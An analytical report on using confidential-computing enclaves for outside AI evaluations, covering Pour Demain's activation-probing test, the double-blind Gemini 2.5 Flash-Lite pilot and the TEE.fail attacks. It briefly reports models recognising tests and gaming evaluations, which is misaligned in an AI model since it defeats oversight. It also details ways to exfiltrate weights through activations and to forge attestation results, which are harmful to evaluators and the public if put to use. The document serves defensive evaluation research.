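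The answers come to 10.24 million tokens. For loading the weights, Asad and Grunseid report a copying speed of 51.6 GB per second in normal mode. In confidential mode, they report about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 in another. The estimate uses both confidential speeds and assumes that all the weights pass through one GPU's connection, though a real server could load eight GPUs in parallel.

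| Stage | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | 3 seconds | 14 to 40 seconds |
| Attest the processor and GPU | Not needed | About 1 second |
| Generate the answers | 67 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Total | 67 minutes | 72 to 73 minutes |

*EnclaveX* reports that attestation took 1.16 seconds for one GPU with the verifier on the same machine. Attestation would take longer with eight GPUs and a remote verifier, but probably not long enough to matter. Hashing the weights would also add some time.

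The choice of loading software could matter more than any of this. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, about 63 GB, with vLLM's default loader in confidential mode. At the copying speed they measured, the transfer would take only about 6 seconds, so most of the delay came from how the loader prepared and sent the data. At the default loader's rate, 140 GB would take more than ten minutes. Their best loader needed 8.4 seconds for the 63 GB, which scales to about 19 seconds for 140 GB. Both times are from confidential mode, so the 34-fold slowdown they describe repairing is a difference between two loaders and doesn't measure the overhead of encryption.

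Even with unpatched software and a 39% loss of throughput, generating the answers would take about 110 minutes instead of 67. This slowdown is a nuisance, but it is far smaller than the processor-only prototype's, which was about 110-fold. Speed is therefore not a serious obstacle for an ordinary evaluation, which a developer might run a few times per model.

Confidential mode would slow a public service all day. A company that needed 10,000 GPUs in normal mode would need about 400 more if throughput fell by 4%, and about 6,400 more if it fell by 39%. Speed therefore matters much more for link 5, which would put the public service in enclaves as well, than for the test itself.

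The slowdown matters for some evaluations. Tests that retrain a model, for example to see whether its safeguards survive, lose more speed on several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that most training runs took 10% to 13% longer, and one that used 8-bit numbers took 24% longer. Recording a model's internals, as in Pour Demain's test, sends far more data back to the CPU. A 39% loss would also matter to an evaluator with only four days of access, who would complete about as much work as in two and a half normal days.

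A slower model can also get a lower score on an agentic test with a time limit. The evaluator can avoid this by limiting tokens instead of time, or by lengthening the time limit after measuring the slowdown on the actual server.

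## Pour Demain's test of model internals on eight H200 GPUs

A model's answers could conceal a dangerous skill that still leaves traces in its internal calculations. Under Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the auditor cannot look for those traces because only one aggregated result leaves the enclave. In 2026 Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels, tested whether an evaluator could study a very large model's internals inside a GPU enclave without taking the weights away. Alejandro Tlaie Boria did the research using enclaves provided by Tinfoil, a confidential-computing company. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report the results on Tinfoil's behalf in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Tinfoil sells the platform, so it has a commercial interest in a good outcome.

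### Four ways to look inside a model

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), "black-box" access means that an evaluator can only send inputs and study the outputs. White-box access adds the architecture, the weights and the activations (the numbers a model computes while producing an answer). Outsiders rarely get more than black-box access today. According to OpenMined's *Model Access for Evaluations*, Pour Demain has argued for a compromise it calls "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can analyse the model's internals but never holds the weights.

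Pour Demain's design allows four kinds of analysis. The simplest is activation capture. For each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers, h, that passes from layer to layer, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this list the residual stream. An evaluator who records it can build a probe, a simple classifier such as

score = v · h,

where she has fitted v to examples of honest and deceptive answers. A high score on a new answer suggests deception even if the text looks harmless.

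Steering changes the activations instead of only reading them. The evaluator replaces h with

h′ = h + αv,

where v now stands for a concept such as "this is a test" and α sets the strength. If she subtracts that concept and the model starts to misbehave, its good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. She should also try random vectors of the same size, because any large enough change can disrupt a model. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need such access because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends, but the argument is sound, since black-box testers have only the text to go on.

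The other two are expert-routing analysis and input gradients. Expert-routing analysis can show whether test questions pass through different subnetworks of a mixture-of-experts model than ordinary questions do. An input gradient measures how much an output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. It might show that an instruction to answer only with A, B, C or D has a surprisingly large effect on whether the model refuses.

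*vLLM-Lens*, the paper that introduces the UK AISI tool Pour Demain used, cites research that found GLM-5 gaming evaluations but did not find the same behaviour in smaller models. Tests in an enclave that could hold only an 8-billion-parameter model might therefore miss this behaviour.

### What each side brings to the enclave

Tinfoil calls the arrangement a verifiable clean room. The developer supplies the weights and the software that runs them, and the evaluator supplies a dataset and the test code. Both agree on the computation and check the enclave's attestation. The test then runs inside the enclave, and the evaluator receives the results. Pour Demain's whitepaper also describes controls that restrict and monitor all outgoing data.

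The developer has to agree to the computation, but the evaluator wants to hide her test from the developer. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which describes a very similar design, proposes a standard interface between the evaluator's code and the model that returns analytical signals but not the raw weights. Both sides could review a short public list of permitted operations, such as "record layer 21" or "apply this probe", while the evaluator kept the questions and the probe secret. The paper also describes three ways to set up the facility, each distributing trust differently, so that more developers might agree to take part.

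Steering creates a new problem for link 3 because the tool, vllm-lens, accepts steering vectors with each request without changing the weight file. Someone could add a vector that makes the model refuse everything, and the hash of the weights would still match the committed model. The signed result should therefore include either a hash of every steering vector or a statement from the measured software that it applied none.

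vLLM-lens is easier to trace to its source code than the Inspect releases described earlier. Its PyPI entry shows that UK AISI published version 1.1.0 through Trusted Publishing, with an attestation that names the source commit and an entry in Sigstore's public log, so a reviewer can find the exact code behind the package. However, vLLM-lens returns recorded activations to the program that sent the request. If that program runs on the evaluator's own computer, the activations leave the enclave unless something in between blocks them.

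### How much the permitted outputs could reveal

An example model of roughly GLM-5.1's size has 744 billion weights stored at one byte each, or 744 GB. It has 80 layers and a residual stream of 6,000 numbers at two bytes each, where the layer count and width are illustrative. An evaluator collects 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each from the model.

| What the evaluator takes away | Size |
|---|---|
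| One two-byte probe score per answer | 20 KB |
| One layer's activations at the last token of each answer | 120 MB |
| One layer's activations at every token | 120 GB |
| Every layer's activations at every token | 9.6 TB |

The full recording is about 13 times larger than the model, so a malicious test program could copy out the weights, labeled as activations, without the file size raising suspicion. If each run could release only 20 KB, stealing the weights would take about 37 million runs.

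A size limit does not protect small secrets, though. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes long, so if the evaluator's program could read the key to the weights, it could hide the key among the probe scores. If the host had kept an encrypted copy of the weights, the host and the evaluator could then decrypt the whole model together. The evaluator's code therefore has to run where it cannot reach the key. Some facts about the model take up even less space than a key. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive, and a single recorded activation list reveals the model's width.

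An honest program can leak weights too, because activations and gradients depend on them. Suppose that one step in the model multiplies a list x by a grid of weights W:

y = Wx.

If x and y each have 6,000 entries, W has 36 million weights. An evaluator who records x and y for 6,000 sufficiently different tokens can solve for all the weights, apart from rounding errors. Gradients reveal the weights even more directly. The gradient of the output y₁ with respect to x is exactly the first row of W, so each such gradient reveals 6,000 weights.

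Real models are harder to copy than this. Activations from the residual stream show what enters and leaves a whole layer, which contains many multiplications with other operations between them, so a thief can't solve for the weights directly. A gradient through the entire model also mixes the effects of all its layers. But with enough recordings, a thief could train a copy of each layer separately, which is probably easier than imitating the whole model from its answers.

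Returning only probe scores would greatly reduce the risk, provided that the developer limits the total number of scores returned across all runs. Without that limit, an evaluator could submit 6,000 probes, each of which picks out one number in h, and reassemble the activations from the scores.

McCann-Sayles and Verma give no estimate of this leakage. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* says that its controls on outgoing data limit how much an evaluator could extract, but that the layer for inspecting the model still needs to be built and tested. Tinfoil says Pour Demain's later technical brief demonstrates the access controls, but a working control can still let too much data out. Until someone measures the leakage, a cautious developer would probably allow probe scores long before raw activations or gradients.

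### The timings and the models behind them

Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200s. At two bytes per weight, the model would need almost 1.5 TB of memory. The eight GPUs have about 1.1 TB in total, so the model must have run in a compressed form. An attested audit would have to commit to the hash of that compressed version, for the same reasons as with the quantized Llama.

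Tinfoil reports that confidential mode added 33% to 38% to GLM-5.1's running time with vllm-lens attached. Its detailed figures do not quite support this:

| How vLLM ran | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Extra time | Extra time for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% | 6.7% |
| Eager mode, without vllm-lens | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% | Not reported |
| Eager mode, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% | 33.4% |

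The times in seconds seem to belong to another model, which Tinfoil does not name. They fit the percentages in the fourth column, not the separate ones for GLM-5.1. The reported range of 33% to 38% therefore seems to combine two models. GLM-5.1's figure is 33.4%, which is a 25% loss of speed by the measure used for the other GPU tests. Tinfoil also does not say whether the times cover a single answer, a batch or something else.

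The extra delay comes mainly from vLLM's eager mode, in which the CPU launches every operation separately. vllm-lens requires this mode because it copies out activations with hooks, small pieces of Python code that run as each layer finishes. A CUDA graph replays only the GPU operations, so the hooks would not run. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) found that launches on Hopper GPUs took about 2.0 to 2.6 times as long in confidential mode.

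The middle row of the table separates the effect of eager mode from that of the hooks. Eager mode alone raised the extra time from 0.049 to 0.525 seconds, and adding the hooks raised it to 0.601. Some of that last increase could be chance, because the timings vary a little. In normal mode, the run with hooks was slightly faster than the run without them.

In normal mode, without encryption, eager mode made the unnamed model about 3.6 times slower. At these rates, a test that takes one hour with CUDA graphs would take about three and a half hours with vllm-lens in normal mode and almost five in confidential mode. An evaluator who wants activations would therefore face most of the slowdown even without confidential mode.

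The slowdown may be much smaller when the GPUs handle many requests at once. *vLLM-Lens* reports that the tool ran about 20% slower than plain vLLM when it processed 1,000 prompts on a 30-billion-parameter model and recorded one layer. It also reports that an evaluation of three lie-detection probes on GLM-5, with 371 samples and 20 H100s outside an enclave, took under six minutes. If confidential mode added a third to that time, the evaluation would take less than eight minutes.

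Better software could probably reduce the delay further. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest running only the hooked layers in eager mode and leaving the rest in CUDA graphs, though nobody had yet done this for the test. An evaluator whose probe reads one layer out of 80 would benefit most.

Tinfoil understates the overhead of confidential mode in ordinary use. Its post of 9 June says the mode typically adds 5% to 7% in production. Two weeks later, Verma and Drean recommended planning for about 14% on busy Hopper servers and 25% to 30% on Blackwell with unmodified vLLM. Against the 14% figure, the overhead when recording activations on H200s would be roughly twice the usual level instead of five times.

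The timings also provide little information about two of the four analyses, expert routing and input gradients. As published, vllm-lens works only with the residual stream, so it supports capture and steering but not these two. Gradients require a backward pass, in which the GPU works back through the layers after producing an output. Training uses the same kind of calculation, so Verma and Drean's training measurements offer a rough guide. Confidential mode reduced the training speed of a 31-billion-parameter model on eight H200s by 18% when they updated all its weights, and by 32% when they trained only a small set of added weights.

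### What a test with public weights leaves open

The experiment is good evidence that speed is no obstacle to studying the internals of a model this large. GLM-5.1 is more than 90 times the size of the Llama model in the Cambridge prototype, and even unoptimised software ran at a usable rate. OpenMined, the nonprofit that Tlaie Boria joined in September 2026, goes further in its publicity for a November event on the research, saying that the obstacle to deep audits is "no longer physics or economics" but the design of institutions.

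That is premature, because leakage is partly a technical question. Anyone can download GLM-5.1, so an evaluator had no reason to steal it and no developer had to decide which activations were safe to release. Nobody with a secret to protect reviewed the test code either. (Google DeepMind did put a proprietary model in an enclave in that August's double-blind tests.) Tinfoil's post also contains no attestation report, weight hash or safety finding, so readers cannot use it to check any of the five links for this run.

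Using eight H200s also exposes the model's partial results to physical attack, because they travel between the GPUs over NVLink, which Hopper does not encrypt. A developer might accept this risk in its own data centre but not in a building the evaluator controls.

Public weights would help in a test of leakage, however. One team could play the attacker and try to reconstruct part of GLM-5.1 using only the outputs that the controls permit. Another could compare the result with the real weights to measure how much had leaked. With a proprietary model, only the developer could make that comparison, and it would have little reason to publish a bad result.

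Such a test would help persuade developers, who must consent to any early audit. *A Blueprint for a Secure EU AI Audit Ecosystem* proposes voluntary pilots first, and mandatory audits only once someone has shown they are feasible. OpenMined proposes a European pilot as the next step, with an evaluator, a governance partner and a frontier AI developer.

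## The double-blind tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

Pour Demain's test put no secrets at risk, but the tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite involved secrets on both sides. In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind put the proprietary model in a GPU enclave, where two outside bodies tested it with questions that they wanted to hide from Google. Evaluators usually reach such a model through its API, the interface that customers' programs use, so the developer receives every question in readable form. They could instead ask for the weights, but according to the partners' technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, no outside evaluator is known to have received a frontier model's weights in order to protect a benchmark.

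### The 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2

OpenMined, which develops the PySyft software, rehearsed the method in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, stood in for UK AISI's confidential questions.

Each organisation set up a server that held its real file and a mock file with the same format but invented contents. A researcher at either organisation could write a test using only the mocks. After both organisations had read and signed the code, the real files were sent over an encrypted connection to an enclave in Microsoft's cloud that used an AMD processor and an H100 GPU. The enclave ran the test, sent the result to the researcher who had started it, and shut down.

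With everyone on one call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the other 96% or so of the time went on agreeing what to run. The total excludes the time each organisation needed to get permission to take part, which Trask and colleagues list among their measures but give no figure for.

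The researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which few companies would allow with a secret model. Participants also had to handle a lot of technical detail, and some wanted a simple sign like the padlock browsers show for secure websites.

### From a signed hash to returned answers

The 2026 pilots ran on Confidential Space, a Google Cloud service that runs programs inside a confidential VM. It supplies the VM's operating system, and Google's attestation service signs evidence of what is running. MLCommons, the benchmarking consortium that supplied one set of questions, had already used Confidential Space to evaluate encrypted medical-imaging models.

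An enclave normally protects one customer from the cloud company. In a double-blind test, two customers share the enclave and also need protection from each other. PySyft handles this second problem by collecting each side's files and code and starting the computation only when both sides have approved it. *Double Blind Evals* sets out seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the inference code, the program that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the prompts and the test code.
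2. One party launches and pays for a GPU enclave containing an approved operating system and PySyft. It can switch the enclave off but has no other privilege over the other party.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions, as in the rehearsal.
5. Each party uploads its files and code over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. It may black out parts of the code.
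6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party they have agreed should receive it.

Both parties have to approve each run, so Google could not secretly repeat the evaluator's test until the model got a good score. However, as with the Cambridge protocol, the public cannot tell how many runs the two parties approved.

### What redaction hides

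In the millionaires' problem, two people want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can both read a short program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running it, and enter their balances. This is harder when the program itself contains secrets. Google's inference code could reveal how Gemini works, and the evaluator's code could reveal how she judges answers. But if the evaluator approves code without reading it, that code might copy out her prompts.

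The partners' solution relies on the fact that a language model's code consists of thousands of elementary operations, many of them available in public libraries such as PyTorch and JAX. An operation that adds two lists of numbers, for example, contains no trade secret and cannot open a network connection. Google can therefore hide a passage of its code, and an OpenMined tool called syft-restrict checks that the passage uses only operations from an agreed list. The evaluator can hide parts of her code in the same way, using a list that also excludes operations that could leak the model.

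This protects the prompts but not the integrity of the result. Steering a model's activations needs only multiplication and addition, and any list of permitted operations that lets a language model run must include both. A developer could therefore hide a line that makes the model refuse more often, and syft-restrict would allow it. To rule this out, an evaluator needs someone she trusts to read the hidden passages in full, such as the independent reviewer suggested earlier for secret questions.

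In the pilot, even the protection for prompts was incomplete. Google ran the model with its own Gemini software because rebuilding it from open-source parts would have taken too much engineering work. Some proprietary operations therefore remained, and the partners acknowledge that they could not inspect or allowlist all the code. The evaluator knew and accepted this. Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) nevertheless states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This claim is true only if none of the uninspected code sends the prompts out.

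A stricter setup could have removed much of this dependence. Google's model server communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine, so it may not have needed a network connection. A small reviewed program could have received the weights, passed prompts to the server and encrypted the answers, while the operating system blocked every other connection from the server. The prompts would then have been at far less risk even if the evaluator had not read Google's code. *Double Blind Evals* does not mention such a block.

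### AVERI's run and Singapore's run

The first evaluator was AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit headed by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage. It used prompts from AILuminate, MLCommons's safety benchmark. MLCommons keeps some AILuminate prompts in reserve for rotation, and no model had processed the ones AVERI used. The prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the answers, which its staff graded.

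The Singapore AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own private prompts, which were meant to elicit harmful content in Singapore's context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google could not see either evaluator's prompts or the model's responses to them. The partners have published little else about this run.

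| | AVERI | Singapore's institute |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Reserved AILuminate prompts | The institute's own set |
| Number of prompts | Not published | Not published |
| Hardware | One 80 GB H100 and an Intel processor with TDX | A GPU enclave in Google Cloud |
| Running time | Not published | Not published |
| Grading | By AVERI staff, after decryption | Not described |
| Result | Confidential report to Google | Not published |

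AVERI's report to Google contained qualitative findings and a small-scale quantitative part, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which draws on an account by AVERI's Carly Tryens. A small sample would limit what even Google could learn from the quantitative part. If AVERI graded 100 answers and found none harmful, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

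*Double Blind Evals* puts the enclave's computing overhead below 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA post, not from the pilot. The partners found legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than speed, which matches the rehearsal. They don't say how long either took, so another evaluator could not use their experience to plan a budget.

Even the description of the hardware gives a clue to the model's size. Google loaded uncompressed weights. If each weight takes two bytes and all of them fitted in the H100's 80 GB of memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite has fewer than 40 billion parameters.

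### How the pilot did on the five links

AVERI had better evidence about the machine than about the model. For link 1, the VM ran on Intel TDX, the H100 was in confidential mode, and the software included NVIDIA's attestation tools. For link 2, Google publishes the operating system's source code and reference values, and outsiders have validated its build process. But nobody outside Google can rebuild a release and get the same hash, because each build needs Google's private signing keys. Go's macOS versions had a similar problem. Google may be able to solve its own by publishing the finished signatures, which are not secret, for others to insert into their builds.

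*Double Blind Evals* describes a stricter design than the one used in the pilot. Each party independently checks the attestation report and compares it with measurements from a reproducible build, without a central verification service. In the pilot, the partners relied on Google's services to sign and verify the report. They acknowledge both shortcomings and plan to revisit them.

The paper is too optimistic about what attestation could do in future tests of cybersecurity skills. It suggests that if a model tried to alter its harness, weights or sandbox, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop at once. But a launch measurement stays the same when a model alters a program that is already running, so stopping the enclave would require a separate program that watches for changes.

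Link 3 is much weaker. *Double Blind Evals* doesn't mention a hash of the weights, whether published in advance or computed in the enclave. The attestation covered the software, and Google then streamed in the weights, so AVERI depended on Google to load the right file. Without hashes, AVERI and Singapore's institute can't show that they tested the same model.

AVERI knew which prompts it had sent, but outsiders have no hash of them either. The technical report gives the benchmark's version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. This is probably a mistake, but it would matter less if MLCommons had published a hash of each version's prompt file.

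For link 4, the attested run ended with the model's answers, which AVERI graded outside the enclave. Grading there had an advantage over the Cambridge protocol, because AVERI's staff could read every answer and notice if the model was evading or misunderstanding questions. But if AVERI published a score, outsiders would have to trust that it had graded the answers correctly.

Google would have the same difficulty if it disagreed with the score. If AVERI reported that 12% of the answers were harmful, Google could not tell whether AVERI had graded them fairly, because it could see neither the prompts nor the answers. To settle such disputes without showing Google the prompts, the enclave could sign a hash of the full transcript. A second grader, perhaps at MLCommons, could then confirm that AVERI had not changed the answers and regrade a sample of them.

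The pilot provides no evidence for link 5. AVERI could not test the public model with its secret prompts, because that would have revealed them to Google. It could have asked both the enclave and the public service a few hundred ordinary questions, but small differences would have been hard to interpret. Google trained the model on its own TPU chips, according to the *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card*. If it also uses TPUs to serve the public, the same weights could give slightly different answers on an H100. The public service may also have filters or a system prompt that the enclave lacked.

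Most of the missing evidence for links 3 and 4 would be easy to produce. PySyft, or another measured program, could hash the weights as they arrive, along with the prompts and the transcript, and have the processor sign all three hashes. Beforehand, Google would commit to the weights and MLCommons to the prompts.

### Google as both developer and host

According to *Double Blind Evals*, an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not collude. A developer that is separate from both companies needs help from at least one of them to cheat. In the pilot, Google was both the developer and the cloud company, and it also controlled most of the software.

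| What AVERI relied on | Who controlled it | How it could fail AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| The chips and their signing keys | Intel and NVIDIA | A false report could carry a valid signature |
| The server | Google | Someone could attack the hardware physically |
| The VM's operating system | Google | A back door could expose the prompts |
| Signing and verifying the attestation report | Google | Altered software could pass the check |
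| The Gemini software | Google | Hidden code could send out prompts or change answers |
| The weights | Google | The model could be more cautious than the public one |
| PySyft and syft-restrict | OpenMined | A bug could let forbidden code run |

Under step 2 of the procedure, the party that launches the enclave has no special power except to switch it off. That is true of a customer who rents a machine, but Google also owns the building, the server and the attestation service. Even if AVERI had launched and paid for the enclave, Google would still appear in five of the table's seven rows.

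OpenMined, which built the software that enforces the rules between the two sides, also has ties to Google. Andrew Trask, the technical report's first author, lists both organisations as affiliations, and fifteen of its thirty authors list Google. Google also helped fund PySyft in its early years. None of this suggests misconduct, and OpenMined's code is open source, but an evaluator with more at stake should have someone without such ties review the code. MINT Research quotes a reply in which Brundage said AVERI took no payment for the work. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts API credits from several, including Google DeepMind.

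The arrangement still protects well against accidental leaks. An ordinary API request can end up in a log and later in training data. *Double Blind Evals* cites evidence of benchmark leaks in roughly half of 31 models, although MINT Research points out that the cited study's abstract doesn't give that figure. Encrypting prompts until they reach the enclave leaves no log for a careless engineer to copy into training data.

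Deliberate cheating is harder to rule out. Google could have built a back door into the operating system, approved false attestation evidence or hidden code in the Gemini software. It had little obvious reason to take such a legal and reputational risk for a few safety prompts used to test a cheap model. But Isaac and colleagues expect the method to be particularly important for cybersecurity tests and evaluations by government bodies. Those prompts could be far more valuable, and a government might reasonably refuse to trust the developer with so much of the system.

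One option is to ask for a different host. The 2024 rehearsal ran in Microsoft's cloud and used attestation services from Microsoft and NVIDIA, so neither Anthropic nor UK AISI owned the machine. It therefore separated the parties better than the Gemini pilot did, although it used no real secrets. But a different host would require Google to place Gemini's weights in another company's data centre, and one aim of the pilot was to let model owners keep weights on their own infrastructure.

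The evaluator could also host the test. NIST, the US standards institute, is starting a programme that tests models on hidden data in its own sequestered environment, beginning with image analysis. This gives the evaluator much better control over the questions, but the developer must trust the evaluator's machines with its model.

A smaller change would leave the enclave with Google but no longer rely on Google for verification. AVERI could check the original Intel quote and NVIDIA report itself, if Confidential Space can supply them, much as CENSUS checked Intel quotes from Google's machines. AVERI would still depend on Google for the operating system, the Gemini code and the physical security of the server.

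### Objections to the pilot

Google DeepMind calls a test double-blind when the model doesn't see the questions in advance and the evaluator can't see the model's weights. Isaac and colleagues compare the model to a student who must not see the exam questions beforehand. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls the same goal mutual privacy, which is a clearer name. It also argues that existing methods neglect the evaluator's privacy in particular, and the pilot was a serious attempt to fix that. In a double-blind medical trial, neither the patients nor the people who judge the outcome know who received the treatment. The pilot was not blind in this sense, because AVERI's graders knew that they were judging Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

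With little extra effort, AVERI could add the kind of blinding used in medical trials by running the same prompts through an open-weight model on its own computers, mixing the two sets of answers, and giving them to graders without saying which model wrote which.

Critics can also object that the partners tested a small, old model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite became generally available in July 2025, and Google described it as the fastest and cheapest model in its family. By March 2026, Google had published results for a newer version in *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026). The partners call the model they tested "frontier class", which is a generous description.

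This matters less than it may seem for a test of the procedure, because the weights were a real trade secret and Google's legal, security and engineering staff had to accept the arrangement. That is a considerable advance on testing with GPT-2. But a leak of an older, cheaper model would have harmed Google less, so its consent is weak evidence that it would do the same with its best model.

Larger models would also need more hardware. A model with 2 trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 2 TB, and a server with eight H100s has 640 GB of GPU memory, so the model would need at least four such servers with encrypted connections between them. The partners say such a cluster is their next milestone. Pour Demain's test suggests that a single large server is already practical, but nobody has yet combined a model of that size with real secrets on both sides.

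The fixed list of prompts also limits the test. People who try to break a model's safeguards usually change their approach after each answer, and a model that refuses 200 prepared prompts may comply on the fifth message of a conversation. PySyft can run more flexible tests, but both parties have to approve the code. In the rehearsal, everything apart from moving files and running the test took almost 27 minutes. At that rate, approving ten rounds separately would take about four and a half hours. It would be more practical to approve one program that lets the evaluator send new prompts to the enclave throughout a session.

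Fixed prompts are useful for comparing models, though. If Google never saw AVERI's prompts, AVERI can use them again on the next Gemini and see whether the results improve. The prompts will gradually lose value if Google learns a little more from each confidential report about which requests succeeded.

Even secret questions might be ambiguous, too easy, or unlike the requests that dangerous users make. A model that has never seen them might also recognise them as test questions. The Information reports that mentions of being tested appeared more often in the output of Anthropic's Mythos model than in that of its predecessors. AVERI could look for signs of such recognition in the answers it decrypted, but outsiders cannot examine the answers or the prompts.

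The lack of published results also conflicts with the standards that evaluators have been developing. UK AISI reports that an international network of institutes agrees that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), similarly recommends that evaluators provide enough information for others to understand and trust their results.

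The partners can fairly say that they were testing a method and that a score from a small sample might have misled people. But AVERI and Singapore's institute could still have published the number of prompts in each category, the grading instructions and the time each run took without revealing any prompts.

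## TEE.fail and the attacks on encrypted server memory

An attested evaluation depends on the processor's signature over the identity of the software and the hashes of the weights and the result. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment can extract the signing key and use it to sign anything. The attack, TEE.fail, exploits the way server processors encrypt their memory, so it works even if the evaluator's software has no mistakes.

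### Encryption that repeats itself

A processor keeps most of its working data in separate memory modules, and the data travels between them along a set of wires, the memory bus. When a confidential VM is running, the processor encrypts the VM's data before sending it out. In simplified form, the method is

c = E(k, a, x),

where x is the data, a is its address in memory, k is a secret key that stays in the processor, and c is the ciphertext on the bus. None of these inputs is random, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

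Suppose a program writes "yes" or "no" to the same address every minute, and an observer sees the ciphertexts 8d1f, 8d1f, 42ba, 8d1f. He cannot decrypt them, but he knows that the third answer differed from the others. If the program's public code shows that the first answer is always "yes", he can read all four. Random keys are much harder to guess than a yes or a no, but software often processes a key in small pieces that each have only a few possible values.

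A stronger scheme mixes in a value that changes with every write, so that the same data encrypts differently each time. It also stores a check value that exposes tampering, and tracks the latest version of the data so that nobody can restore an old copy unnoticed, a property called freshness. Intel's earlier SGX enclaves on PCs had these protections. According to *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, the server version dropped them as Intel raised the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The old limit was too small for workloads such as an 8-billion-parameter model with 16 GB of weights.

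### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

To see memory traffic, an attacker places an interposer, a device that records or alters the traffic, between the processor and a memory module. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) showed that an observer could learn secrets from the memory addresses a program used, which SGX did not encrypt. But that kind of equipment cost around $170,000, according to Chuang and colleagues, so companies that built services on TEEs could dismiss such attacks as impractical outside a laboratory.

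Researchers disclosed two attacks on encrypted server memory in autumn 2025. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, recorded memory traffic on servers with the older DDR4 memory and extracted an SGX signing key. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirected memory traffic on Intel and AMD machines. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the two attack devices at between $50 and $1,000.

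TEE.fail, from researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix, followed on 28 October. It works on DDR5, the memory in current servers, including those that run TDX. The team built its equipment from second-hand parts and attacked a fully updated machine with Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate".

Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel server's long-term certification key from repetitions in memory traffic. Each Intel server has such a key, which a small Intel program holds in encrypted memory and uses to certify the quoting enclave's key for signing quotes. They could then create their own signing keys and certify them as genuine. CENSUS's earlier finding that the quoting enclave's public source matches the signed program does not protect against this attack, because the attacker no longer uses that program.

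*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the attack takes about 15 minutes. It also reports that the researchers signed a quote with nonsensical measurements, and that the quote passed verification at the highest trust level.

Better protection for Intel's signing programs would not be enough, because Chuang and colleagues also took a key directly from an application's SGX enclave without attacking Intel's attestation. On AMD's recent Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, inside a confidential VM. This is less serious than extracting AMD's own attestation key, but it could still compromise an evaluation. In the Cambridge protocol, for example, the enclave's private key decrypts both the weights and the questions, so a host that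 extracted it could read both.

### How a stolen processor key defeats the GPU's report

These experiments did not break the H100, whose memory is inside the chip's package, where a device on the server's memory bus cannot reach it. But only the driver ties an H100's report to a particular confidential VM, and the evidence that this driver is running is the processor's quote. An attacker who can forge the quote does not need to run the driver, or even a confidential VM.

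Chuang and colleagues showed this with dstack, a Phala toolkit for running containers in TDX. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

If the developer in the earlier worked example has an extracted key, they can wait for an outsider to send a nonce and use that nonce to get a real report from an idle H100. The hashes of the weights and harness are already public. The developer then invents a result, hashes it, fills in REPORTDATA as the loader would have, and signs with the extracted key.

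| Link | What the forger supplies | Why the check succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Genuine chips | A quote signed under a stolen key, and a real report from an idle GPU | Both signatures lead back to the makers |
| 2. Expected software | The approved measurements | The forger copies them from the published reference values |
| 3. Committed model, harness and data | The published hashes | The forger copies these too |
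| 4. Result from that run | The hash of an invented result | No independent record of the run exists |
| 5. Same model in public use | A signed record with each answer, if the service provides such records | Users check the same kind of quote |

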